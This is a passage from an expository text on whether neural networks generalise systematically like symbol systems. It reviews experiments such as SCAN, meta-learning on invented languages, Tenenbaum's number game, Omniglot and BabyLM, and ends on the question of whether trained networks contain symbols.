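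This is much weaker evidence that people do it the same way. In 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues compared this network's preferences for the past tenses of invented verbs with people's. The match varied between training runs, and even when they combined many runs, the network matched people less well than an older rule-based system did.

The rule account also has trouble with the human evidence. If a rule applies to any stem, the stem's sound and meaning should not matter. McClelland and Patterson argue that people are sensitive to both when they form regular past tenses, and that children acquire the regular pattern gradually. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won, but noted that language researchers had absorbed the network's main ideas. Both sides could be partly right if people have a general pattern that applies to almost anything but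 works a little better on familiar-sounding verbs.

### Copying a number

Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, studied the question of new items with about the simplest rule there is, which is to output the input unchanged. In one version, from *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2001), a network learns to copy binary numbers, with one unit for each digit. All the training numbers are even, such as 1010, 0100 and 1110, so they end in 0. After training, the network copies new even numbers correctly, but given an odd number such as 1111, it usually outputs 1110. People who see the same examples answer 1111.

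The learning rule explains this. Back-propagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. In training, the last input unit is always at 0, so the change to every weight leaving it is

step size × error signal × 0 = 0.

The weights from the last input unit never move from their small random starting values. The last output unit always has a target of 0, so training lowers its bias until it stays off. Suppose the bias ends at −4 and the weight from the last input unit to the last output unit is 0.1. When the input is 0001, the last output unit receives a total of −4 + 0.1 = −3.9, which the S-shaped function turns into 0.02, so the network outputs 0000. Each output unit has its own weights, so learning to copy the other three digits does not help the last unit copy its own. Marcus called this training independence.

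The network's behaviour is consistent with its training examples, which fit "copy the first three digits and write 0" just as well as "copy everything". Its inductive bias differs from ours.

A designer can change that bias by making all the positions use the same weights. Each output digit is then the S-shaped function of w × (input digit) + b, with the same w and b at every position. The first three positions contain both 0s and 1s, so training might arrive at w = 8 and b = −4. With these values, a 1 gives a total of 4 and an output of 0.98, and a 0 gives −4 and an output of 0.02. The last position uses these values too, so the network copies a 1 there even though no training example had a 1 in that position. Networks that read a sequence one element at a time share weights in this way.

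Attention goes further because it separates choosing a position from copying the value there, so the network can copy whatever value it finds. This makes copying easy to learn but does not guarantee that the network will learn it. A transformer also has information about position, so it could still learn to always write 0 in the last place, since every training example fits that rule too.

Sharing weights across positions also does not help with a symbol that has never appeared in any position. If the digit 2 is added with its own unit, the weights from that unit are untrained, like those from Marcus's last digit. Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations over variables, which treat every value alike, and that networks can have these if their design provides them. On this view, the success of a network with shared weights supports the symbolic account as much as it supports connectionism.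 Connectionists can reply that the designer supplied only the sharing, and that the network still had to learn to copy through training.

### Commands in an artificial language

Marcus's example is tiny, and by 2017 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one word at a time, were translating between languages well. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, therefore tested them on SCAN, a larger artificial task in which a network turns commands into sequences of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means repeating a right turn and a jump four times. SCAN has six actions and 13 words, which combine into 20,910 commands.

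Lake and Baroni trained 180 network designs five times each and varied which commands they held back for testing. The table gives the best average result of any design.

| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All longer commands using "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| All commands that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
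| All longer commands using "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The random test consists mostly of new combinations of parts that the network often saw in its training commands, and networks did very well on it. One design trained on just 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right, which shows that networks do much more than memorise.

The "jump" test is like "dax twice". In training, the network sees "jump" on its own many times, along with "walk twice", "run around left" and many similar commands, but "jump twice" appears only in the test. "Turn left" was much easier because the network had also seen its action, a left turn, in training commands such as "walk left".

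The network's internal patterns help to explain the failure. Lake and Baroni compared the patterns for different commands on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", but the closest pattern to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network generalises from one verb to another when it represents them similarly, and it did not learn to represent "jump" like the other verbs because "jump" had never appeared where they do. Adding some longer commands with "jump" to the training data helped. With eight of them the network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%, whereas a person would need one at most.

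Even networks that scored well had odd gaps. In one typical run on "turn left", the network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted that networks would have gaps like this.

The same weakness appeared in translation. Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy" to English–French training data 1,000 times, with "je suis daxiste" as the translation. They then tested the network on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It got all eight right with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions in the training data.

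Some critics questioned whether the test was fair, because a network that has seen "jump" only on its own has little evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, avoided this problem by testing new combinations of words the network had seen in many contexts. In one case, they removed every command containing "around right" from the training set but kept commands containing "around left" and "right". Recurrent networks failed again, so unfamiliar words were not the only problem. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights all along a sequence, did better on SCAN, but their errors followed no rule either.

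Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, raised the opposite worry, that SCAN can be too easy. They reversed the task so that networks had to recover commands from actions, which is harder because several commands can produce the same actions. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on this version, so success on SCAN is only a limited guide to how a method will do on other tasks.

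### Longer commands

A network can handle every part of a command and still fail on the whole if it needs more actions than any command in training. The command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 25 actions. "Jump around left" takes 8, so doing it twice takes 16. "Walk opposite right" takes 3 (two right turns and a step), so doing it three times takes 9. The training set contained all these words, but no command that needed more than 22 actions.

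Any system that makes occasional errors should do somewhat worse on longer sequences, since one wrong action makes the whole answer wrong. If a network gets each action right 98% of the time, it will complete 24 actions correctly 62% of the time (0.98²⁴) and 48 actions 38% of the time. But this would produce a gradual decline, and the main network in the study dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions.

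Part of the difficulty was stopping at the right point. When the researchers gave the networks the number of actions to produce, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. It was then right on about 96% of the commands that needed 24 actions and 23% of those that needed 48.

Researchers have since solved the length test in several ways. In 2020 Xinyun Chen and colleagues trained a network to operate a small symbolic machine, and the network got every long command right. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google scored at least 99% on every SCAN test, including length, using a large language model with only 14 examples in its input. The model first broke a command into shorter commands, then translated them in order, using each answer to build the next. It wrote its answers in a compact notation that used numbers for repetition, and an ordinary program expanded them into actions.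 This kept the model's own output short and avoided much of the problem with length. The result shows that a language model can find the right structure, but leaves partly open whether it can carry that structure out step by step over a long sequence.

### Learning to learn new words

Lake and Baroni suggested in their SCAN paper that networks might learn to generalise systematically by practising on many related problems, which is called meta-learning. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they applied this to an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights and called their method meta-learning for compositionality.

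Each practice problem is a small invented language. Four of its words stand for coloured circles, and three stand for operations on neighbouring words. In the language that they also taught to people, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. So:

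- "dax fep" is red red red
- "wif blicket dax" is green red green
- "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green

The network receives a set of worked examples and a new phrase in one input, and has to produce the circles. It trains on 100,000 languages, and the words change meaning from one to the next, so memorising what "dax" means doesn't help. The network can only succeed by working out the meanings from the examples. Its weights stay fixed during testing, as they do when a language model learns in context.

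Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, with 14 examples to study and ten new phrases. People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. About a quarter of their mistakes came from translating each word into one circle, even the words that stood for operations. They also tended to keep the circles in the order of the words, even where "kiki" should have reversed them.

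The network got 82.4% of answers right overall and 77.8% on the longer ones. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs was right every time. It also made errors like people's, partly because Lake and Baroni had replaced some of the correct answers in training with the kinds of errors people make, at about the rate people make them. A symbolic model that applied the right rules but had the same kinds of lapses predicted people's answers on this task about as well as the network did. The network was clearly better on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without any examples.

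Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN, this time creating practice problems by shuffling the meanings of words of the same kind, so that "jump" might mean walking in one problem and looking in another.

| SCAN test | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 100% | 99.98% |
| New uses of "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| "Around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
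| "Opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |

These results show that a transformer can apply familiar operations to new items and combinations, but that its design alone does not ensure this. The shuffling teaches the network that all verbs behave alike, which is most of what it needs for the "jump" test. A symbolist may fairly say that the researchers supplied the rule through the training data. Someone interested in how children learn may find this less troubling, because children also get plenty of practice with words that behave alike.

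The method got none of the long commands right. Lake and Baroni say that the network can handle a test phrase unlike any of the examples that accompany it, but cannot be expected to do so unless the problem as a whole resembles the practice problems. It also cannot produce a symbol outside its vocabulary, which is a new form of Marcus's last-digit problem. A mechanism that copies symbols directly from the input could fix this.

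### How far the practised rules extend

Two groups have since tested the trained networks that Lake and Baroni released. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 languages set aside for checking the network during training. In 179 of them, the same three operations had already appeared together in a training language, though the words naming them may have differed. The network may therefore have recognised familiar sets of operations instead of working them out. This does not apply to the language used in the comparison with people, which Lake and Baroni had kept out of training in every version.

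Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on every phrase, and its lowest scores among 200 languages were 41%, 52% and 54% correct. In the lowest-scoring language, the only example of a word meaning "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", and the network tended to treat both as "thrice". Because these are the three worst results, they do not show how the network usually performs. The researchers also seem to have tested the version trained to imitate human mistakes, which should get some answers wrong.

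Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this problem in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* by testing the best-performing version, which was trained only on correct answers. They kept the language and worked examples from the human experiment and generated 100 new phrases. They then tested each phrase under every assignment of words to colours. Changing the assignment should make no difference to anyone following the rules.

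| Result across all assignments | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Always right | 51 |
| Sometimes right | 24 |
| Never right | 25 |

One phrase that they examined closely has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is a colour that the examples show only on its own. The answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. The network gave this in 46% of cases. Another 24% of its answers fit an unintended but arguably defensible grouping of the words. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that it had succeeded on the nearly identical "blue surround blue after blue thrice". That phrase is a much easier test, though, because the answer is six blues even if the network confuses which colour goes where, so success on it was weak evidence of systematicity.

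The network's accuracy on the red and blue phrase also depended on details that should not matter. It was 62% when the colour shown only on its own was green and 16% when it was yellow. Lake suggested that the fixed order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling the order raised accuracy on the phrase from 46% to 64%, but accuracy was still lowest for yellow, at 41%. So the order of the examples explains some of the failures, and a rule-follower would ignore that order.

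They then changed the meaning of "thrice". All the operations in training had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a word that repeats a colour any number of times in that range, although less reliably towards the top. It could not learn a word that repeats a colour nine times, or one that repeats it once, leaving it unchanged. In these languages it even failed to copy answers that were present in its input.

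The failure at nine is one of length, because the network never had to produce more than eight circles in training. Repeating a colour once is different, because the answer is a single circle, which the network could produce when it translated a colour word. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any operations that produce four circles, and these could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although they had practised three and five. This is the most damaging result, because neither length nor an unfamiliar symbol can explain it. The network seems to have learned a set of separate repeating operations rather than the general idea of repeating something n times.

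Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody tested people on these new phrases and rules. People might well score below 100% on the 100 phrases, since they were right only about 80% of the time on the original ones. But it is very hard to believe that someone who had learned words for repeating three times and five times could not learn one for four.

Their results show less about neural networks in general, because they come from one small transformer trained only on invented languages with a narrow range of operations. Lake and Baroni had already warned that it would not go beyond what it had practised. The method produces systematic behaviour within the range of the practice problems, so that range has to be wide. The results also leave open the older question of why there are no minds with arbitrary gaps.

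Large language models are the obvious examples of systems that have had wide practice. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that broad training is not enough, citing Lake and Baroni's own supplementary test, in which GPT-4 scored only 58% on the invented-word task. That is a fair point about GPT-4, but a score from a 2023 model is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

Lake has become more optimistic about networks. In their 2025 paper, Lake, Griffiths and colleagues accept that new architectures alone do not bring systematicity, but they find the evidence from language models more positive. For instance, a model can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes in the style of Shakespeare, a combination it is unlikely to have seen in training. The researchers still see a gap between networks and people but describe it as smaller than ever. They note that meta-learning on suitable languages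 and better ways of encoding position have considerably improved how networks handle length.

Invented languages are one way to test a model whose training text is unknown. But a large language model's training text includes descriptions of repeating things once, four times and nine times, so these particular rules would probably not reveal a weakness in it as they did in the small transformer. A test of the same kind would need operations that people do not already have words for.

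## Learning from few examples

Any finite set of examples fits many rules. Every learner faces this problem, including the small transformers that could repeat a colour three or five times but not reliably four.

Suppose someone has chosen a set of whole numbers between 1 and 100 and says that it includes 2, 8, 16 and 64. Of the 2^100 possible sets, 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, contain all four numbers. Half of these contain 32 and half contain 87, so a learner that considers all sets equally likely should give each of those numbers a 50% chance of belonging. Forty more examples would not change its estimate for any number it had not yet seen, so it can memorise the examples but cannot generalise from them.

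To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias that makes it prefer some of the remaining sets. Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given standard. If two learners draw on the same examples and one needs a tenth as many, the difference must come from what each brought to the task. Griffiths and colleagues therefore treat the amount of data that language models need as evidence that the models lack human-like biases.

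A strong bias helps only if it suits the problem. A learner that could consider only two sets, the powers of two and the odd numbers, would identify the powers of two from the single example 16, but it could never learn the multiples of ten. A bias can also come from earlier learning, so the number of examples a learner needs is hard to interpret without knowing what it had already learned.

### The number game

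Joshua Tenenbaum studied this problem experimentally in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. Eight people saw examples from a hidden set of numbers up to 100 and rated how likely 30 other numbers were to belong to it. When the only example was 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they gave ratings that fell gradually with distance from the examples.

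Tenenbaum explained all three patterns with one Bayesian model. The model starts with a prior probability for each candidate set. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if that set is the right one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. To predict whether a new number belongs, it adds up the resulting probabilities of all the sets that contain that number.

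The likelihood rests on the assumption that the examples come at random from the hidden set. If the set has s members, the probability of n particular examples is (1/s)^n, so smaller sets get more credit, and their advantage grows with every example. There are seven powers of two up to 100 (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. After four examples, the ratio of their likelihoods is

(1/7)^4 ÷ (1/50)^4 = (50/7)^4 ≈ 2,600.

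If the set were all the even numbers, it would be a remarkable coincidence that all four examples were powers of two. After 16 alone, the ratio is only about 7, so the even numbers are still a serious possibility, which is why people's ratings are spread out.

| Candidate set | Members | Advantage of "powers of two" after 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 7 | 1 | 1 |
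| Even numbers | 50 | 7.1 | 2,603 |
| All numbers from 2 to 64 | 63 | 9 | 6,561 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The last row shows why likelihood is not enough. The peculiar set without 4 and 32 makes the examples almost four times as likely as the powers of two do, yet nobody thinks of it. Tenenbaum's model avoids it because its prior covers just 5,083 sets, consisting of every unbroken run of numbers and 33 sets with a simple mathematical property, such as the squares or the multiples of ten. The model gives zero probability to the rest of the 2^100 possible sets. This very strong bias accounts for most of the model's ability to learn from few examples.

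Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version based only on similarity and 47% for one that always chose the smallest matching set. The same approach worked for learning words. People who saw one toy dalmatian called a "blicket" were unsure how far the word extended, while those who saw three dalmatians applied it only to dalmatians. These results are good evidence about how people weigh examples, but they do not explain where people's candidate sets come from, because Tenenbaum chose the model's sets to resemble the ones people use.

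*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on 255 sets of examples from the same game and compared its answers with people's. The model barely generalised from a single example, but with four it matched the Bayesian model about as well as people did. The variant of the Bayesian model that best fitted o1-mini's answers ignores the prior and picks whichever set makes the examples most likely. Given only 16, it picks the set containing only 16. The other models tested, including GPT-4o, generalised even less well. These models are now old, so the result mainly shows that a model can have learned a lot of mathematics and still lack people's bias on a simple task.

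### Characters as small programs

Tenenbaum later worked with Brenden Lake and Ruslan Salakhutdinov on a harder problem, learning a handwritten character from one example. Their 2015 *Science* paper, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, introduced Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In the paper's main test, a person or a program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing gives an error rate of 95%.

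Their model represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the pen strokes, the simpler movements that make up each stroke, and how each stroke joins the earlier ones, for example by starting at the end of the previous one. The model first learns from 30 other alphabets which movements are common, how many strokes characters tend to have, and how much people's drawings of the same character vary. Shown a new character, it searches for programs that could have produced the image and keeps the five best. It then adjusts these programs to fit each of the 20 candidates and chooses the candidate they fit best.

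| Learner | Error rate after studying 30 alphabets | After studying 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Character-drawing model | 3.3% | 4.0% to 4.3% |
| People | 4.5% | |
| Network designed to compare pairs of images (2015) | 8.0% | |
| Standard image network (2015) | 13.5% | 22.3% to 24.0% |
| Prototypical network (tested in 2019) | 13.7% | about 30% |

People answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so they could probably get their error rate below 4.5%. The model also drew new versions of a character. Judges asked to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

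The model's error rate rose to 14.0% when it was limited to treating each character as a single stroke, and to 11.0% when the researchers disrupted what it had learned about how drawings of the same character vary. This supports their claim that building concepts from reusable parts helps a learner generalise. But the comparison with networks was not quite even, because the model was trained on recordings of how people moved the pen, while the networks were trained only on images. The researchers also built into the model the fact that characters consist of pen strokes, and nobody knows how to write an equally good description of dogs or chairs.

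Later networks improved mostly on easier versions of the test. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of results. Networks had error rates of 2.5% to 6% when the 20 characters came from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. One network reached 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, better than people, but its designers had quadrupled the number of practice characters by rotating them and had added distorted copies. On the original test with the original practice set, the best network-like system in the review had an error rate of 7.3%. Plenty of practice could therefore make up for a weaker bias, but nothing in the review matched the drawing model when practice was scarce. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a method that uses no practice characters and has good but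 not excellent accuracy.

General-purpose models have since learned from far more images, but they still have trouble with unfamiliar characters. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of Omniglot characters and asked whether they were the same. This test differs from the 2015 one, and guessing would score 50%.

| Pair of characters | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
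|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, same size and angle | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Omniglot, one character shrunk | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Omniglot, one character rotated | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Printed Latin letters, one shrunk | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The models could recognise familiar letters when their size changed but often failed with unfamiliar ones, so this ability seems to depend partly on experience with particular alphabets. People hardly need such experience to see that a small copy of a shape is the same shape.

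### How much language a child hears

The difference in data is largest for language. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people need 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language, while large language models learn from trillions. A child who heard 50 million words by the age of five, or about 27,000 a day, would take a million years to hear ten trillion at the same rate.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models, which also learn programming, law and dozens of languages from the same text. A fairer test is to train a network on about as many words as a child hears and test only its grammar. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, does this, limiting entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. The 2026 edition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

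The usual grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the strongest systems. The best scores were 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, both from GPT-BERT, a 2024 competition entry. The winners of the 2025 competition did not beat it on this test. People's pooled answers score 96%, while individuals score closer to 90%.

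Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider most revealing. English turns "The boy is smiling" into the question "Is the boy smiling?", which fits both a rule that moves the first "is" to the front and a rule that moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The boy who is hungry is smiling". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the boy who hungry is smiling?", a mistake that children rarely make, although they seldom hear sentences that would show which rule is correct. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues review, networks trained on speech to children tended not to follow the main-clause rule. A model based on GPT-2 scored barely above chance on such questions, and training it on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help.

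Noam Chomsky used cases like this to argue that children are born with constraints specific to grammar. Some researchers think language models refute this, because they learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models do this only with far more text than a child hears, so they do not show that a child could do the same. But the failure of models trained on less text does not prove Chomsky right, because a child's advantage might come from a more general bias, or from things that text leaves out, such as a parent pointing at a dog. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) adds that a model trained on so little data mostly reflects its own design and starting weights, so its failure is evidence about that kind of network, not about every learner without an innate grammar.

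The models have some advantages over children. The current competition rules allow ten passes through the text, whereas a child hears each sentence once, and several winning models also trained on a lot of written text. But the kind of text made little consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either Wikipedia or conversations with children got the same score on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models do not learn the way children do.

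### Building the bias in

One answer to where a good bias comes from is that learners start with it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants have core knowledge, a few early systems for thinking about objects, other agents, number and space. In a well-known experiment from 1992, Spelke's team let four-month-old babies watch a ball drop behind a screen. The babies looked longer when the screen rose to show the ball beneath a shelf that should have stopped it, which suggests that they expected solid objects not to pass through each other. Four months is long enough to learn something about falling objects, so such experiments show that the knowledge comes early more clearly than they show that it is innate. (The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to require little beyond core knowledge.)

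Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues applied this idea to AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They proposed giving machines a basic grasp of physics and of people's goals, along with the ability to build concepts from parts and explain events by their causes. They left open whether children are born with this knowledge or acquire it very early. One of their examples was video games, which networks trained for hundreds of hours to play but people pick up in minutes. Much of a person's advantage comes from already knowing things like what a ladder is for or that falling is dangerous.

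Gary Marcus wants the built-in part to be more explicitly symbolic. In a 2018 essay, he proposed that AI systems start with ways to represent objects, sets, places and causes, and with the operations over variables that would have solved the last-digit problem. These are general tools, unlike the facts in Cyc, so nobody would have to write down all of common sense. Researchers would still have to know which tools to build in, and much of their disagreement is about this.

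### Learning the bias

The other answer is that a learner can acquire its bias by practising on many related problems, as the meta-learning experiments with invented words suggested. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with image categories. A network that practises on many small problems in which shape decides the category will come to expect shape to matter in a new problem. A network of the same design will acquire a colour bias if colour decides the category instead.

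McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, gave a network a preference for simple rules by training it on many small learning tasks. The tasks used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "some As followed by the same number of Bs". In each round, a symbolic program generates a language, with shorter definitions more likely. A copy of the network trains on some strings from that language and is tested on others. The procedure uses the test result to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy learns better. After 25,000 rounds, the network learned 56 test languages about as well as a symbolic Bayesian learner, and much better than an ordinary network.

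Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, dispute that this amounts to a Bayesian prior. The scoring covered only the 25 most common strings of each language, many of which the network had met in training. They tested the network on longer strings from the language in which a run of As is followed by an equal number of Bs. It had trained on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 As, and it stopped at the right point for strings of up to 38 As but for none beyond that. The symbolic learner had found the rule, which is right for any length. The network also began to overfit when trained on a language for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had allowed.

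How damaging this is depends on the aim. Longer strings are rarer in this language, and only about one in five million has more than 38 As. The network had generalised well beyond its examples and was right on almost every string it would meet, although its predictions were slightly worse on average than the symbolic learner's. The method works well for learning quickly from little data, but it did not give the network the rule itself, which is what Marcus and other symbolists were asking for.

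As in Lake and Baroni's experiments, the researchers supplied the bias through their choice of practice problems. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, used a much less specific source of practice. They trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences. A new small, random system of equations generated each sequence, and none contained a word of any real language. The trained network then processed Wikipedia articles in six languages while its weights stayed fixed.

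The network was scored on how well it predicted each next byte, in bits. A score of 8 bits is equivalent to guessing at random among all 256 possible bytes, and a score of 2 bits to guessing among four equally likely ones. The network started at 8 and reached between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language, after a million bytes. In English that is roughly 180,000 words, or about what a child hears in a week. The network also learned to count from examples in its input, and it could usually tell which of two numbers was larger.

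Predicting bytes is much less than knowing a language. On source code, the network needed 1.54 bits per byte and a standard compression program needed 1.82, so much of the network's skill may be a strong general ability to spot repeated patterns. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also tuned their generator's settings by how well the results carried over to real text, which let in some knowledge of language. Even so, the experiment shows that training can teach a network to learn from its input without teaching it the content.

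Large language models seem to acquire a similar ability as a by-product of scale. Their training text contains countless lists, translations and worked exercises in which the early items help to predict the later ones. Griffiths and colleagues therefore regard in-context learning as a kind of meta-learning. They argue that a network can have a completely different inductive bias after training, so an experiment on an untrained network is weak evidence of what a trained one can learn from a few examples.

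### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case against building in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Sutton argued that methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods based on researchers' understanding of a problem. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat those with more human knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical learning overtook hand-built knowledge of words and sounds, and in vision, neural networks overtook hand-designed features. Sutton wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher but limits progress in the long run. Sutton expected two general methods, search and learning, to keep improving with more computation.

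Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that image networks succeeded partly because their designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. On this view, people still supply much of the ingenuity, but they now put it into designing networks and collecting data. Marcus had made a similar point about AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules of each game and a method for searching ahead. Sutton could accept most of this, since search is one of the general methods his essay recommends. The remaining disagreement, which Goel described, is over whether assumptions built into a network's wiring count as knowledge.

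The machine-learning researcher Max Welling raised a more practical objection, that learning from data works only where there is enough of it. The Omniglot results fit this well, since a network beat the drawing model only after training on far more characters. Even then, people had decided that a distorted character should still count as the same one. Text was plentiful enough for Sutton's prediction to hold for language, and the large language models that followed his essay are the best evidence for it. The prediction is much weaker where data are scarce and nobody can generate more, as with rare diseases.

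### A child's experience or evolution

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while an untrained network starts with random weights. Comparing a child's 50 million words with a model's trillions overlooks this difference because it treats training as the equivalent of childhood. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich argue that evolution gives a child the ability to acquire any language, and that a model has to get the equivalent from its training data. On this view, training corresponds to evolution, and a child's learning should be compared with what a trained model can learn from its input.

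One weakness of the analogy is that evolution could not teach anyone English, and whatever it passes on must fit into a genome far smaller than a large language model. A model's training text, by contrast, contains English, along with the facts and exercises that people later use to test the model. Training therefore combines the roles of evolution, childhood and a very long education, and nobody yet knows how much of the text serves each role. The experiment with artificial sequences is useful here because it leaves out the language and facts found in ordinary training text.

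Some researchers object that words are the wrong thing to count. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10^15 bytes to the brain, some 50 times the data in the text used to train a large language model. Children do learn about the world from much more than speech, but visual data does not explain how they learn grammar so quickly, because children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, with at most modest delays.

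The right comparison depends on the question. A company paying for data and computing cares about the total amount used. Someone studying how children learn grammar needs a model that starts with no more than a newborn has, and BabyLM comes closer to that than any commercial system. Someone who wants to know how quickly a trained model learns can count the examples it needs for something it hasn't seen, such as a newly invented script.

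## Whether trained networks contain symbols

Two learners can need the same number of examples and get the same new cases right while working quite differently inside, so test scores alone cannot show whether a trained network contains symbols. To find out, researchers have to decide what would count as a symbol inside a network and then look for one.

### What would count as a symbol

A network's internal states are lists of numbers, so nobody will find the word "Victoria" written in one. But a state might still do the work that "Victoria" does in a rule system. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, points out that even Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a symbol system. The open question is whether ordinary training produces one. A state has a good claim to be a symbol if it meets four conditions:

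- Later steps treat it as one thing or another, not as a matter of degree.
- The network reuses it, so that "circle" has the same representation in every context.
- It does not depend on particular content. A state for "the one who loves" should be the same for Mary as for John.
- Later steps use it, so that changing it changes the output in the way its supposed meaning predicts.

Pavlick's group trained image networks to give invented names, such as "dax", to pictures that combined a shape, a layout and a kind of stroke. The names were the only labels used in training. The networks still represented a circle in the same way whichever name the picture had, and the researchers could remove the information about shape without harming the information about layout. This is good evidence of reuse but weaker evidence of independence from content, since a circle is itself content.

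Some philosophers would object that such a state in a network only approximates a symbol or "merely implements" one. Pavlick thinks this dispute can wait, because it matters only if the network's version and the traditional symbol predict different behaviour in people, and experiments can then decide between them.

### Tokens on the page and directions in the network

A language model's inputs and outputs are tokens, which are as discrete as the symbols in MYCIN. This alone does not make the model symbolic, since an image classifier also outputs a word. Between input and output, a language model's layers operate only on lists of numbers, and the dispute is about whether those contain symbols.

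A model that solves a problem step by step may write "44 + 58 = 102", read this back and continue from it. The "102" is a discrete symbol that later steps can use, so the model and its text together resemble a person with pencil and paper. How much this matters depends on whether the written steps produce the answer or only accompany it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For models like this, the written symbols may explain less of how the model reaches its answers.

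Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction inside the network. The activations in one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and moving that point along a particular line strengthens or weakens the concept. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models. When they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

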